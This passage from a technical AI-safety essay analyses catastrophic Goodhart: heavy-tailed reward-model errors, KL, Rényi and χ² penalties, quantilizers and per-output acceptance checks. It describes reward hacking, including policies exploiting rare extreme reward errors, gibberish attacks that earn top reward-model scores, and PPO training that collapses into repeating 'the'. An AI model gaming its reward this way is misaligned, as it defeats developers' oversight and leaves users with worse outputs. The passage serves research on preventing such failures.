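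to the KL divergence once t exceeds c. The other outputs became slightly less likely, so their contribution is negative. Because the tail is heavy, P(X > t) exceeds e^(−a·t) for any chosen a once t is large enough. The logarithm is then below a·t and the divergence below a·c. Since a can be as small as one likes, the divergence goes to zero as t grows, while the gain in the mean stays at c or more. The constant c was arbitrary, so the gain can be as large as one likes.

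For example, suppose P(X > x) = x⁻² for x ≥ 1, which gives a mean error of 2. Errors above 10⁶ have probability 10⁻¹² under π₀ and average 2 × 10⁶. An agent that raises their probability to 10⁻⁵ adds 20 to the mean error, with a KL divergence from π₀ of about 0.00015 nats. The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds, with c = 10.

| Threshold t | Probability under π₀ | Probability under the agent | Density ratio | Added to mean error | KL divergence, in nats |
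|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² | 10⁴ | 20 | 0.082 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁷ | 20 | 0.00015 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 10¹⁰ | 20 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |

The KL divergence falls from each row of the table to the next, while the density ratio rises. A limit of 100 on the ratio would rule out all three agents. The gain can also be much larger than 20. Moving 10⁻⁵ of probability to errors above 10¹² raises the mean error by 20 million, with a KL divergence of about 0.0004 nats.

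If the error instead has an exponential tail, with P(X > x) = e^(−x), an agent within 0.00015 nats of π₀ can raise the mean error by at most 0.017, and raising it by 20 would take about 17 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any light-tailed quantity, a limit on KL divergence limits the mean, and the change in the mean goes to zero as the divergence does.

The agent in the second row would also be hard to catch, since it produces an extreme error only once in 100,000 outputs.

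### Policies that write one token at a time

Kwa and colleagues show that the failure can still occur when a language model chooses its output one token at a time. Their argument uses two features of ordinary text generation: adding a token to a text has only one possible result, and the reward depends only on the finished text.

The construction multiplies the probability of each finished text by a factor that depends only on its reward. Texts with the same reward keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the new and original distributions over texts equals the divergence between the corresponding distributions over rewards. The policy can produce the new distribution token by token by sampling each token from its conditional probability under that distribution, given the text so far. The divergences at individual tokens then add up, on average, to the same small total.

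Comparing the states that two policies visit, instead of their actions, does not help if the comparison still uses KL divergence. The χ² divergence, which Laidlaw and colleagues used to compare visited states, reflects the change and is about 100 for every agent in the table.

### What happens to true utility

The construction raises the proxy reward, but its effect on true utility depends on the tail of V.

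If V is light-tailed, a small KL divergence keeps its mean close to the reference level. For a normal V with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.00015 nats can change the mean by at most 0.017. The proxy reward can therefore rise without limit while true utility falls back to what the reference policy achieved. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. The name is rather strong for an agent no worse than the one that training started from, but training would look like an enormous success if judged by the proxy reward, even though it had achieved nothing.

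If V has a heavy lower tail, a small KL divergence does not limit how far expected V can fall. Suppose h is a hidden harm with the x⁻² tail, V = −h, and the error is X = 2h, so the proxy reward U = V + X = h increases with the harm. The agent in the second row of the table then raises expected proxy reward by 20 and lowers expected true utility by 20. Moving the same probability to harms above 10¹² lowers expected true utility by 20 million.

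### Quantilizers under heavy-tailed error

The cost bound still holds because it requires only that the cost have a finite mean. If we treat the error X as the cost, the x⁻² tail gives it a mean of 2 under the base distribution, so the bound limits a 0.01-quantilizer's expected error to 200. The expected error is actually at most 20, because the largest 1% of errors are those above 10, and they average 20. The score therefore overstates the quantilizer's true utility by at most 20 on average, however V and X are related. An agent known only to be within the same 4.6 nats of π₀ can have an arbitrarily large expected error.

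A limit on the loss does not guarantee a gain, however. Ties aside, a quantilizer that ranks outputs by U draws from those with U at or above some cut-off t, so its expected true utility is E[V | U ≥ t]. Kwa and colleagues studied this quantity as a second model of optimisation. They prove that it returns to E[V] as t grows, under three conditions:

- V and X are independent.
- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. If the sum of two independent draws of X is huge, one of the draws is almost certainly responsible for it.
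- V has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail than X.

Under these conditions, the quantilizer's gain in true utility approaches zero as q shrinks. An enormous score could come from an exceptional V, an exceptional X, or moderately high values of both, but the heavy tail makes an exceptional X by far the most likely cause. The tail is also so flat that V hardly affects the chance of reaching the cut-off. For example, an output with V one unit higher might need an error of 999,999 instead of 1,000,000, and those errors are almost equally likely. A very high score therefore carries almost no information about V.

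Suppose V is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The table gives an exact quantilizer's expected true utility for three distributions of independent error. The Laplace distribution has an exponential tail in both directions.

| Fraction q | Normal error, standard deviation 1 | Laplace error, scale 1 | Power-law error, tail x⁻² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
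| 0.01 | 0.997 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| 10⁻⁴ | over 0.999 | 0.76 | 0.02 |

With the power-law error, the best choice is a q of about 0.56, which gives 0.80. Selecting any harder makes the agent less useful.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves the same three-way split for best-of-n when V has a limited range. As n grows, expected true utility approaches its maximum under normal error, levels off under Laplace error and returns to the reference level under heavy-tailed error. This return can be too slow to notice. Under Student's t distribution, which has a power-law tail with exponent ν, the remaining gain shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/ν). At n = 512, this factor is about 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but 0.81 for ν = 30. In the paper's simulations, true utility declined within 512 samples for ν up to 6 but not for ν = 30.

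Kwa and colleagues ran similar simulations with up to 65,536 samples. They gave V twice the standard deviation of X wherever X had one. In five of six cases with lognormal or t-distributed errors, true utility rose until n reached about 100 to 1,000 and then declined. With errors from the Lévy distribution, true utility never rose significantly above its starting level. The Lévy distribution has an infinite mean, so the cost bound would be useless there too.

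A designer who knows only how well the score correlates with true utility can't tell which case applies. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) suggests a rough rule for independent power-law errors, which is that the selected fraction should be at least √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation. At ρ = 0.99, that minimum is about 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. For normal errors, the paper's corresponding rule allows fractions as small as about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ at ρ = 0.99.

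### Light-tailed error

Kwa and colleagues also state that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then true utility at the optimum of KL-penalised training grows without bound as the penalty weight β goes to zero.

A short proof uses the formula for the optimum, which multiplies each output's reference probability by e^(U/β) and rescales. That weight factorises:

e^(U/β) = e^(V/β)·e^(X/β).

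Because X is independent of V, the second factor has the same average at every value of V, and rescaling cancels it. Under the optimum, V therefore has its reference distribution reweighted by e^(V/β), exactly as if the score contained no error. Its mean is

E[V·e^(V/β)]/E[e^(V/β)],

which rises as β falls and has no limit if V has none.

The proof requires E[e^(U/β)] to be finite, since otherwise no optimum exists. A light tail guarantees this only when β is large enough. Suppose V is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and X is exponential with a mean of 1. For β ≤ 1, the training objective has no maximum. For β above 1, the optimum raises expected true utility by 1/β, so the gain is always less than one standard deviation. β can approach zero only if the tails fall faster than every exponential, as the normal distribution's do.

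### When error depends on utility

Independence is the more doubtful assumption, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that it seems to fail in practice. Their counterexample shows that errors that average zero at every level of utility are not enough. V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is zero when V lies outside the range from −1 to 1, and normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V lies inside it. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from ordinary outputs with noisy scores, because the noise reaches high values more often than V does. Under ever stricter selection, expected true utility approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among the noisy outputs, selection still favours those with V close to 1.)

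Gui and colleagues prove a general version for normal errors whose spread depends on V. As n grows, best-of-n converges to whichever value of V has the noisiest scores. If the worst outputs have the noisiest scores, best-of-n ends up worse than picking at random, even though the errors are not heavy-tailed. In one simulation where this happened, the proxy still had a ranking accuracy of 83%.

When reward error is heavy-tailed, dependence between the error and true utility can make an agent harmful rather than merely useless. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses an example where true utility V is exponential with a mean of 1 and the largest errors fall on the outputs with the lowest utility. If the error has the x⁻² tail, outputs with errors above x have an average utility of only x⁻². A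 quantilizer that keeps the top 0.25% of outputs by score has a cut-off near 20 and an expected true utility of about 0.0025, compared with 1 for the reference policy. In this family of examples, utility falls faster when the power-law tail is lighter, so tail thickness alone does not determine the damage.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where true utility goes to minus infinity as the selected fraction q shrinks, even though the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of utility. This happens because the error's tail is thickest where utility is lowest. The result is consistent with the cost bound, whose limit on the expected error grows as 1/q.

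### The tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They observed total rewards rather than errors because nobody can measure true utility separately. A light-tailed total suggests a light-tailed error, although heavy tails in the error and in true utility could in principle cancel.

They first scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The Pythia model's rewards looked roughly normal. Starling's had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and the plots were ambiguous. For a more realistic base distribution, they then had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens. Starling's rewards for these looked roughly normal.

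One of their tools was the Hill estimator, which averages the logarithms of the ratios between the largest values in a sample and a threshold just below them. For a power law with tail x⁻ᵏ, the estimate settles near 1/k as the threshold rises. On random tokens, Starling's estimate was about 0.20 at high thresholds, which would correspond to a tail of x⁻⁵, but it fluctuated at lower ones. On Llama's text it never settled, so it gave no evidence of a heavy tail.

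Random sampling rarely produces extreme outputs, so they also searched for high-reward token sequences with an algorithm developed for attacking language models' safeguards. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's text, but Llama gave it a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama and would gain only 0.026 in average reward. At the same distance, an agent could instead select from roughly the best one in 600,000 of Llama's outputs.

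This calculation gives a test for any high-scoring text. Suppose its log-probability is −L and its reward exceeds the average by R. Producing it with a small probability p adds roughly p·L nats of KL divergence and raises the expected reward by p·R. Catastrophic Goodhart requires texts whose R is far larger than L. In the search, R was 2.6 and L was 1,340. In the power-law example, L grows only with the logarithm of R, so a large gain in reward requires little KL divergence.

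These tests are limited because a sample of 16,000 gives little evidence about events with a probability of 10⁻¹², and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The Hill estimator also can't detect every heavy tail. Lognormal tails and tails such as e^(−√x) are heavy by the definition, but their estimates approach zero as the threshold rises, as they do for light tails. For e^(−√x), at least, the missing guarantee matters little in practice.

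Tail estimates can also make tails look heavier than they are. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimated the tails of toxicity scores for text from four language models. On the original scale, from 0 to 1, the estimates suggested extremely heavy tails, which is impossible for a score with a maximum. After a transformation that removed the limits, the tails looked light. In another test, adding noise to a model's input seemed to make the tail much heavier in a sample of 2,000 prompts, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was only a thirtieth as large. Zhou also points out that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a full tail model or test its stability across thresholds. The toxicity results are not direct evidence about reward models, but they are a good reason not to rely on a single tail plot.

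*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) rescales each prompt's rewards to run from 0 to 1, applies a Hill estimate to them, and calls the tail heavy if many responses score close to the maximum. The rescaled rewards are bounded, so they can't be heavy-tailed in the sense that matters for catastrophic Goodhart.

### High scores for gibberish

Later attacks found much higher rewards than Kwa and colleagues' search did. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to get high scores from a reward model. Their method, TOMPA, replaces each token this attacker model writes with another according to a fixed rule, so the reward model receives meaningless text. The attacker receives only the resulting scores.

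The main target was a Skywork reward model that had ranked first on a standard benchmark. The table gives the average scores.

| Text | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.42 |
| Reference answers from GPT-5 | 17.48 |
| TOMPA, first replacement rule | 33.64 |
| TOMPA, second replacement rule | 43.78 |

Under the second rule, all 800 attack texts outscored GPT-5's answers to the same prompts, although the scores had averaged −18.15 before training. Random gibberish scores badly, so high-scoring gibberish must be rare, and 30,000 random sequences could easily include none of it.

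This is strong evidence that a reward model can be badly wrong, but not that its error is heavy-tailed under a reference policy. The attackers used no KL penalty, and the test needs the texts' log-probabilities as well as their scores. Kwa and colleagues' best sequence had a log-probability of about −10 nats per token. At that rate, an attack text of 2,048 tokens would have a log-probability of about −20,000. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 200 nats from the reference policy, and its average reward would be about 0.26 above GPT-5's. The attack texts are repetitive, so a language model might give them a much higher probability, but a reward of 44 is still far from what catastrophic Goodhart requires.

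Zhang and colleagues, the separate group that produced the earlier results on Rényi divergence, ran a similar attack with a KL penalty. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the reward kept rising, but the score from a second reward model not used in training rose and then fell. The upper tail of the target's rewards also grew. However, they compared this tail only with that of a normal curve, which an exponential tail would also exceed. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence of overoptimisation under a KL penalty than of a heavy tail.

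### Overoptimisation without heavy tails

Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already reported in 2023 that as training or selection moves a model further from its starting point, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true objective eventually declines. They called this overoptimisation.

If reward models have light tails, the fall in true utility in the 2023 study is hard to reconcile with the positive theorem, since independent light-tailed errors should not cause such a fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on utility. Text that exploits a reward model's mistakes may also have features people dislike. They also suggest that a better search might find heavy tails in open models, or that the reward models in the 2023 study might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

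Gui and colleagues' data favour dependence. They tested 13 reward models on each of five tasks with checkable answers, using public sets of 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of responses by score was at least as accurate as the average response. The six exceptions were all in code generation. In one of them, selecting with a Starling 7B model lowered accuracy as soon as there was more than one response to choose from, and by 16.5 percentage points at n = 32. Starling 7B-alpha is the model whose rewards had looked roughly normal on Llama's text.

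They also tested what predicts such failures. The spread of scores in the upper tail did worse than guessing. The accuracy of top-scoring responses on separate data predicted failures very well, as did the reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy. An engineer who wants to know whether harder selection is safe should therefore check top-scoring outputs against the truth, not just plot the scores. But Gui and colleagues prove that no finite set of responses can rule out a decline at larger n.

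### Whether training would find the bad policies

The theorem proves that policies with huge proxy rewards and tiny KL divergences exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and describe these policies as one family among many that score well. They expect that proxy reward and KL divergence would more likely grow together under an ordinary penalty, which could leave room for real improvement.

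Kwa and colleagues are more worried about developers who adjust the penalty to hold KL divergence at a target. An agent can use this fixed amount of divergence to give better answers or to make occasional extreme errors. Extreme errors raise proxy reward far more per nat, so they think that true utility would probably fall back to the reference level. This argument is plausible but not decisive, because extreme errors require so little divergence that an agent could do both. With 0.5 nats, an agent could raise a normal V by one standard deviation. Using 0.00015 of those nats for the extreme errors in the power-law example would reduce the gain by less than a thousandth. Whether training would preserve the better answers depends on the optimiser.

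In practice, training won't sample an event with a probability of 10⁻¹², so it can reach the extreme rewards only if a path of gradually increasing rewards leads to them.

Kwa and colleagues provided such a path in an experiment with Pythia 1B. They treated an ordinary reward model's score as true utility and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. They then trained the model with PPO, adjusting the KL penalty to steer towards a target divergence. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" unusually often. Later it consisted largely of "the", and the proxy reward passed 10⁹. The error was artificial, and the collapse was visible, unlike the nearly undetectable policy in the proof. But the experiment shows that a KL penalty with a target doesn't prevent the failure when training can reach the extreme rewards step by step.

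Zhang and colleagues used a milder method to make the reward heavy-tailed. They raised the size of each reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept its sign, which preserves the ranking of responses but exaggerates the extremes. Under a KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference, while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Rényi penalties gave better results. An exact quantilizer would have behaved the same before and after the transformation, because the ranking did not change.

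Developers can prevent the failure in the theorem by capping the reward. If U has a maximum, an agent gains almost nothing by taking extreme outputs with a tiny probability. Researchers who train agents on Atari games already clip score changes to between −1 and 1. Capping works well when the extreme values are mistakes, but it introduces a new error when they are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose reward equals its profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and with a capped reward the agent would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

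## Penalties, run-time checks and tests that could restore the bound

Instead of capping the reward, a designer can replace the KL penalty with one that weighs large density ratios more heavily.

### Rényi penalties

Under a limit on the Rényi divergence from the reference policy π₀, the best policy comes closer to a quantilizer as the order α rises. Suppose one output exceeds the policy's cut-off score by 1,000 times as much as another. The first output's density ratio is 1,000 times as large as the second's at order 2, but only twice as large at order 11.

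Zhang and colleagues, who derived this policy, also prove that such a limit prevents unlimited growth in the proxy reward. They assume that the probability that the reward is more than x from its average falls at least as fast as e^(−x^θ), up to constants. This allows heavy tails such as e^(−√x), where θ is ½. A policy with a Rényi divergence of at most ε can then raise the average reward by no more than a constant multiple of (ε + a constant)^(1/θ), plus another constant.

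The theorem's constants are large. If the reward has the tail e^(−√x) and the order-2 divergence is at most ln 100, the theorem allows the average reward to rise by more than 500, while Hölder's inequality limits the rise to 45.

The theorem also covers only the proxy reward. A policy could satisfy it while causing much more of some harm that the reward leaves out. Hölder's inequality covers such harms, but the order-2 bound still allows the one-in-a-billion catastrophe to reach a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴.

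The tail condition matters too, because it implies that every moment of the reward is finite. Power laws don't satisfy it. Suppose P(X > t) = t^(−1.5) for t ≥ 1, so that X has a mean of 3 and an infinite variance. An agent raises the probability of values above t to 10/t and otherwise follows the reference policy. Those values average 3t, so the mean rises by about 30 whatever t is. The agent's χ² divergence, which is its average density ratio minus 1, is about

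(10/t)²/t^(−1.5) = 100/√t.

This is 0.1 for t = 10⁶ and 0.00001 for t = 10¹⁴. A χ² penalty can therefore approach zero while the mean stays 30 higher, and replacing 10 with a larger number makes the increase arbitrarily large. For a tail t^(−k), the same happens at every order α for which α/(α − 1) is greater than k, so preventing it here would require an order above 3. An exact 0.01-quantilizer requires no choice of order, and its mean is at most 65.

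Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi penalties of every whole order from 1 (KL) to 10 on rewards raised to high powers. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, for up to 1,500 steps and evaluated it regularly on 128 held-out prompts. The stronger reward model's score collapsed under KL but usually rose and then levelled off under the higher orders. The pattern was the same when they added heavy-tailed noise to the reward instead of raising it to a power.

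In the paper's version of the gibberish attack, the second reward model's score fell under KL, but both models' scores rose and levelled off at orders 2 and 4. This is encouraging, but a higher score from a second reward model doesn't show that the text improved.

All the runs used the same penalty weight. Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so the higher orders also imposed a stronger penalty. The results don't separate the benefit of changing the type of penalty from that of strengthening it, and a better-tuned KL penalty might have produced some of the same benefit. Zhang and colleagues also don't report the largest density ratios, which would show whether any of these policies satisfied a useful cost bound.

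### Chi-squared penalties

Adding a χ² term to the KL penalty gives a much better limit on the density ratio when rewards have a known range. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, study the penalty

β·KL(π‖π₀) + (β/2)·χ²(π‖π₀).

At the optimum, an output's density ratio ρ satisfies

ρ + ln ρ = (r − Z)/β,

where Z is the same for every output. If rewards run from 0 to R, the left-hand side can differ by at most R/β between any two outputs. Some output must have a ratio of 1 or less, because the ratios average 1 under π₀. For that output, the left-hand side is at most 1. So for every output,

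ρ + ln ρ ≤ 1 + R/β,

and no ratio can exceed 1 + R/β.

The KL penalty alone allows a ratio of up to e^(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that limit is about 22,000, compared with 8.8 under the combined penalty. To guarantee a ratio of at most 100, β has to be at least 0.22 with KL alone, but only about 0.01 with the combined penalty.

The difference matters most when the learned reward is wrong for a rare action. In an example adapted from Huang and colleagues, a familiar action has a base probability of ½ and a reward of ½. Another action has a base probability of 1 in 2,000 and a true reward of 0, but the learned reward model gives it 1 because the action never appeared in the training data. All other actions have a reward of 0. With β = 0.05, the KL optimum takes the misjudged action 96% of the time, while the combined optimum takes it 0.5% of the time.

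With the combined penalty, a training error of a given size also leaves less room for catastrophe. With the KL penalty and β = 0.1, a policy can take the catastrophic action one time in 1,000 and score only about 0.001 below the optimum. With the combined penalty, a policy with the same shortfall can take the action with probability at most about 5 × 10⁻⁶. That is 200 times lower, but still far above the 10⁻⁷ that a 0.01-quantilizer allows. At a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁶, a trainer who estimates the penalty from samples would have to draw about 200,000 outputs, on average, to see the action once.

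Huang and colleagues' main theorem bounds the average reward lost by their method, χPO, which learns from n comparisons between pairs of the reference policy's answers. χPO's average true reward falls short of any chosen policy's by at most an amount proportional to √(K/n), where K is the chosen policy's average density ratio (100 for a 0.01-quantilizer). For methods without this protection, the shortfall can depend on the largest K among all the policies they might learn, including very bad ones.

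The theorem assumes that true rewards have a known range, that people's choices follow a standard statistical model, and that the network can represent the exact optimum. The best β also depends on unknown quantities. None of this limits a rare harm that the comparisons leave out, so the cost bound has to come from the limit on ρ.

In their experiment, a language model with about a billion parameters learned to summarise forum posts. They compared χPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that learns from comparisons and uses the KL penalty alone. GPT-4o judged how often each model's summaries beat a baseline.

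| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

There is hardly any difference at the usual setting (first row). The χ² term mainly protects against training too long or with too weak a penalty, and the second row shows that this protection is incomplete.

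Laidlaw and colleagues assume a known correlation between proxy and true reward instead of a known reward range. For a single decision with a normally distributed proxy and a correlation of 0.9, their formula guarantees that a 0.1-quantilizer raises true reward by at least 0.50 standard deviations. For a 0.01-quantilizer, it guarantees only that true reward falls by no more than 1.86 standard deviations. A guaranteed gain at q = 0.01 requires a correlation above about 0.96.

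Their experiments compare χ² and KL penalties on the states and actions that a policy visits. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty weight for each method.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty | χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
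| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Small gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Any penalty is far better than none. The χ² penalty beats KL in every row, but the difference is large only in the gridworld. The chatbot's gain of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between runs, and its "true" reward came from a larger reward model. On the pandemic task, a KL penalty on states alone scored −10.24, better than either penalty in the table. These averages can't show how the penalties affect very rare harms.

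Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that recent projects have dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, because it slows training and may not improve results. They instead penalise large training gradients, reasoning that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change to the model changes the reward a lot. This method outperformed a KL penalty in their tests with reward models, rule-based rewards and AI judges. But it deliberately doesn't keep the policy close to the reference policy, so it provides no cost bound, and they acknowledge that they have not shown it avoids mistakes where the reward is flat but wrong.

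### Checking each output

An engineer can restore the bound for a trained policy, however it was trained, by checking each output before using it. Let π be the trained policy, γ the base distribution and M the desired limit. The agent follows three steps:

1. Draw an output a from π.
2. Accept it with probability min(1, M·γ(a)/π(a)).
3. If the check rejects it, draw a new output from γ and use that one.

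Let δ be the overall probability of a rejection. The agent's probability of producing a is

P(a) = min(π(a), M·γ(a)) + δ·γ(a) ≤ (M + δ)·γ(a).

Since δ can't exceed 1, the density ratio is at most M + 1 on every output. With M = 99, the agent satisfies the cost bound for q = 0.01 exactly.

Suppose a trained policy takes the one-in-a-billion catastrophic action one time in 1,000. With M = 99, the check accepts that action about once in 10,000 attempts, so its probability falls to just under 10⁻⁷ and the expected cost falls from 1,000 to about 0.1. The check does this without anyone needing to know which action is catastrophic. If the policy exceeds the limit nowhere else, the check changes only about one decision in 1,000.

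The check rejects a draw with probability δ, the total probability mass by which the policy π exceeds M times γ. If π is an exact 0.01-quantilizer and M is 100, the check never rejects. Most decisions take only one draw, compared with a hundred for best-of-100.

The check needs the probability of each output under both models. For a language model, this is the product of the token probabilities, but the engineer has to compute it from the distribution the agent samples from, including any temperature or truncation. If π's true probability for some output is κ times the computed figure, the M in the bound becomes κ·M for that output.

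Models that reason before they answer are harder to check, because many lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer. The engineer can check the reasoning and the answer together. A limit on the ratio for every such pair also limits the ratio for every answer, since an answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its pairs. But γ then has to produce reasoning similar to the model's, or the check will reject nearly everything.

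More importantly, the engineer's model of γ has to be accurate, because the check limits harm only relative to that model. If the model gives the catastrophic action a probability of 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁹, the check lets the policy take that action with a probability of about 10⁻⁴. The check corrects errors in the trained policy but not in the learned base distribution.

The check can also remove all the benefit of training. The evidence on language-model agents suggested a typical density ratio of about 10¹⁷ over a run of 20 actions. With M = 99, the check would accept such a run about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so the agent would imitate γ, which is safe if γ is safe. The check is therefore most useful for a policy that training has already kept near the limit, for instance with percentile rewards or a χ² penalty. The penalty makes rejections rare, and the check handles the outputs that the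 penalty missed.

### Checking a run of actions

An agent that acts in the world can't wait until the end of a run to reject it, but it can apply the check to the run so far. The world's responses have the same probabilities whichever policy the agent follows, so they cancel out of the density ratio.

Let L be the largest ratio the run has reached so far. The agent accepts each proposed action with the probability that makes its overall chance of having accepted every action so far equal to min(1, M/L). After the first rejection, it follows γ until the run ends.

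For a run of T steps, the density ratio is then at most T·M + 1, which is the sum of the contributions from each way the agent can produce the run. Following π throughout contributes at most M because of the check. Switching to γ at the first step contributes at most 1. Each of the T − 1 later steps at which the agent could switch contributes at most M, because the check had already limited the ratio for the part before the switch.

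With 20 steps and M = 5, the factor is at most 101. Checking each action separately with the same M would allow a factor of 6²⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁵. However, the agent gets roughly one decision's worth of selection for the whole run, as it does when it quantilizes over plans.

### The same check in copyright protection

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, developed a very similar check for a different harm, a model reproducing a copyrighted work from its training data. They compare the model with a "safe" model trained without that work, which could reproduce it only by coincidence. If the density ratio of the model to the safe model is at most 2ᵏ, the model's chance of reproducing the work is at most 2ᵏ times the safe model's chance.

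Training a separate safe model for every work would take far too much compute, so Vyas and colleagues split the data in two and train one model on each half. If each work appears only once, at least one of the two models has never seen it. Their check accepts an output from the main model p with probability min(1, 2ᵏ·q/p), where q is the lower of the probabilities that the two half-data models give that output.

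After a rejection, their method draws from p again instead of falling back on a trusted model. If the check accepts a share v of draws, the ratio can reach 2ᵏ/v. Suppose 2ᵏ is 100 and the check rejects 90% of draws. The ratio can then reach 1,000 with redrawing, but only 100.9 with a fallback to γ. Redrawing is worse because over-represented outputs get repeated chances to pass the check.

A quantilizer's designer can fall back on a single distribution that is supposed to be safe in every respect. Vyas and colleagues can't do the same with either of their half-data models, because each may have memorised works from its own half of the data.

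They also offer a version based on KL divergence. It bounds the probability of copying only if the log density ratio is usually close to its average, and it adds an error term for the cases where the ratio isn't close. This term plays the same role as excess mass in the cost bound.

The guarantee has gaps that carry over to quantilizers. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) shows that a model can satisfy the definition and still let people copy works word for word. It explains that the guarantee covers a single prompt chosen independently of the training data, not a series of prompts, which might extract a work piece by piece. A check on single outputs likewise can't prevent a harm that an agent spreads over many of them, such as the share trades that spell out a program.

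### Consensus sampling

An engineer could apply the consensus sampler of Kalai and colleagues to just two models, π and γ, assuming that at least one is safe. The sampler would accept a draw in proportion to the smaller of the two models' probabilities and return no answer after R rejections. An exact 0.01-quantilizer overlaps with γ by only 0.01, so each attempt would succeed 1% of the time, and with R = 100 the sampler would return no answer 37% of the time. The acceptance check with M = 100 would pass every draw, so an engineer with good reason to trust γ should use that check instead.

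Consensus sampling is more attractive when γ itself is in doubt. Kalai and colleagues prove that if most of the models are safe and overlap, refusals become exponentially rarer as R grows. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the sampler refuses at most 0.9ᴿ of the time. This limit is 35% for R = 10 and 0.5% for R = 50, but at R = 50 the risk can be up to 50 times the safe models' average.

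In the test with hidden credit-card numbers, the sampler declined 37% of the time with R = 1, 23% with R = 2 and 10% with R = 3. The paper describes the test as a sanity check. The unsafe source gave probability 1 to its own picture, which made its outputs unusually easy to detect.

The method should work better against hidden triggers than against jailbreaks. To succeed, an attacker has to plant a trigger in more models than the sampler can tolerate. Some jailbreaks work on many models at once, so agreement between those models is no evidence of safety. The method also suits yes-or-no decisions, on which models often agree, better than long texts.

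### What testing can show

Without a limit on the density ratio, an engineer might try to show by testing that the agent rarely causes harm. If the probability of a failure is p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n tests without a failure give a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n on p.

| Upper limit to establish | Tests needed without a failure |
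|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million (the 0.01-quantilizer's limit) | 30 million |
| 1 in 1 billion (the base distribution's rate) | 3 billion |

Reviewers also have to recognise every failure. If they notice only half, the engineer needs twice as many tests. The tests have to resemble the situations the agent will face, and the agent has to behave in them as it would in use. Retraining the agent afterwards weakens the evidence, because the new policy may behave differently in situations the tests did not cover.

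The cost bound is valuable partly because it lets an engineer use evidence about γ, which may already exist, in place of a track record that a new agent lacks. Suppose people have made three billion comparable decisions without a catastrophe. The 95% upper limit on the probability of catastrophe under γ is then one in a billion, so the limit for an agent with a density ratio of at most 100 is one in 10 million. This evidence doesn't carry over to a learned model of γ unless the model's density ratio to the people's behaviour has a known limit.

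Testing density ratios is easier than testing for harm, because no one has to review the outputs or know what a catastrophe would look like. For each output drawn from π, the engineer can compute max(0, 1 − M·γ(a)/π(a)), the probability that the acceptance check would reject it. The average over many outputs estimates the excess mass. If the engineer runs the check and sees no rejections in 30 million draws, the excess mass is below 10⁻⁷ with 95% confidence. In the running example, that adds at most 0.1 to the expected cost. The test still takes 30 million draws and assumes that costs have a cap, but neither is needed if the engineer leaves the check on.

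### Forecasting rare behaviour

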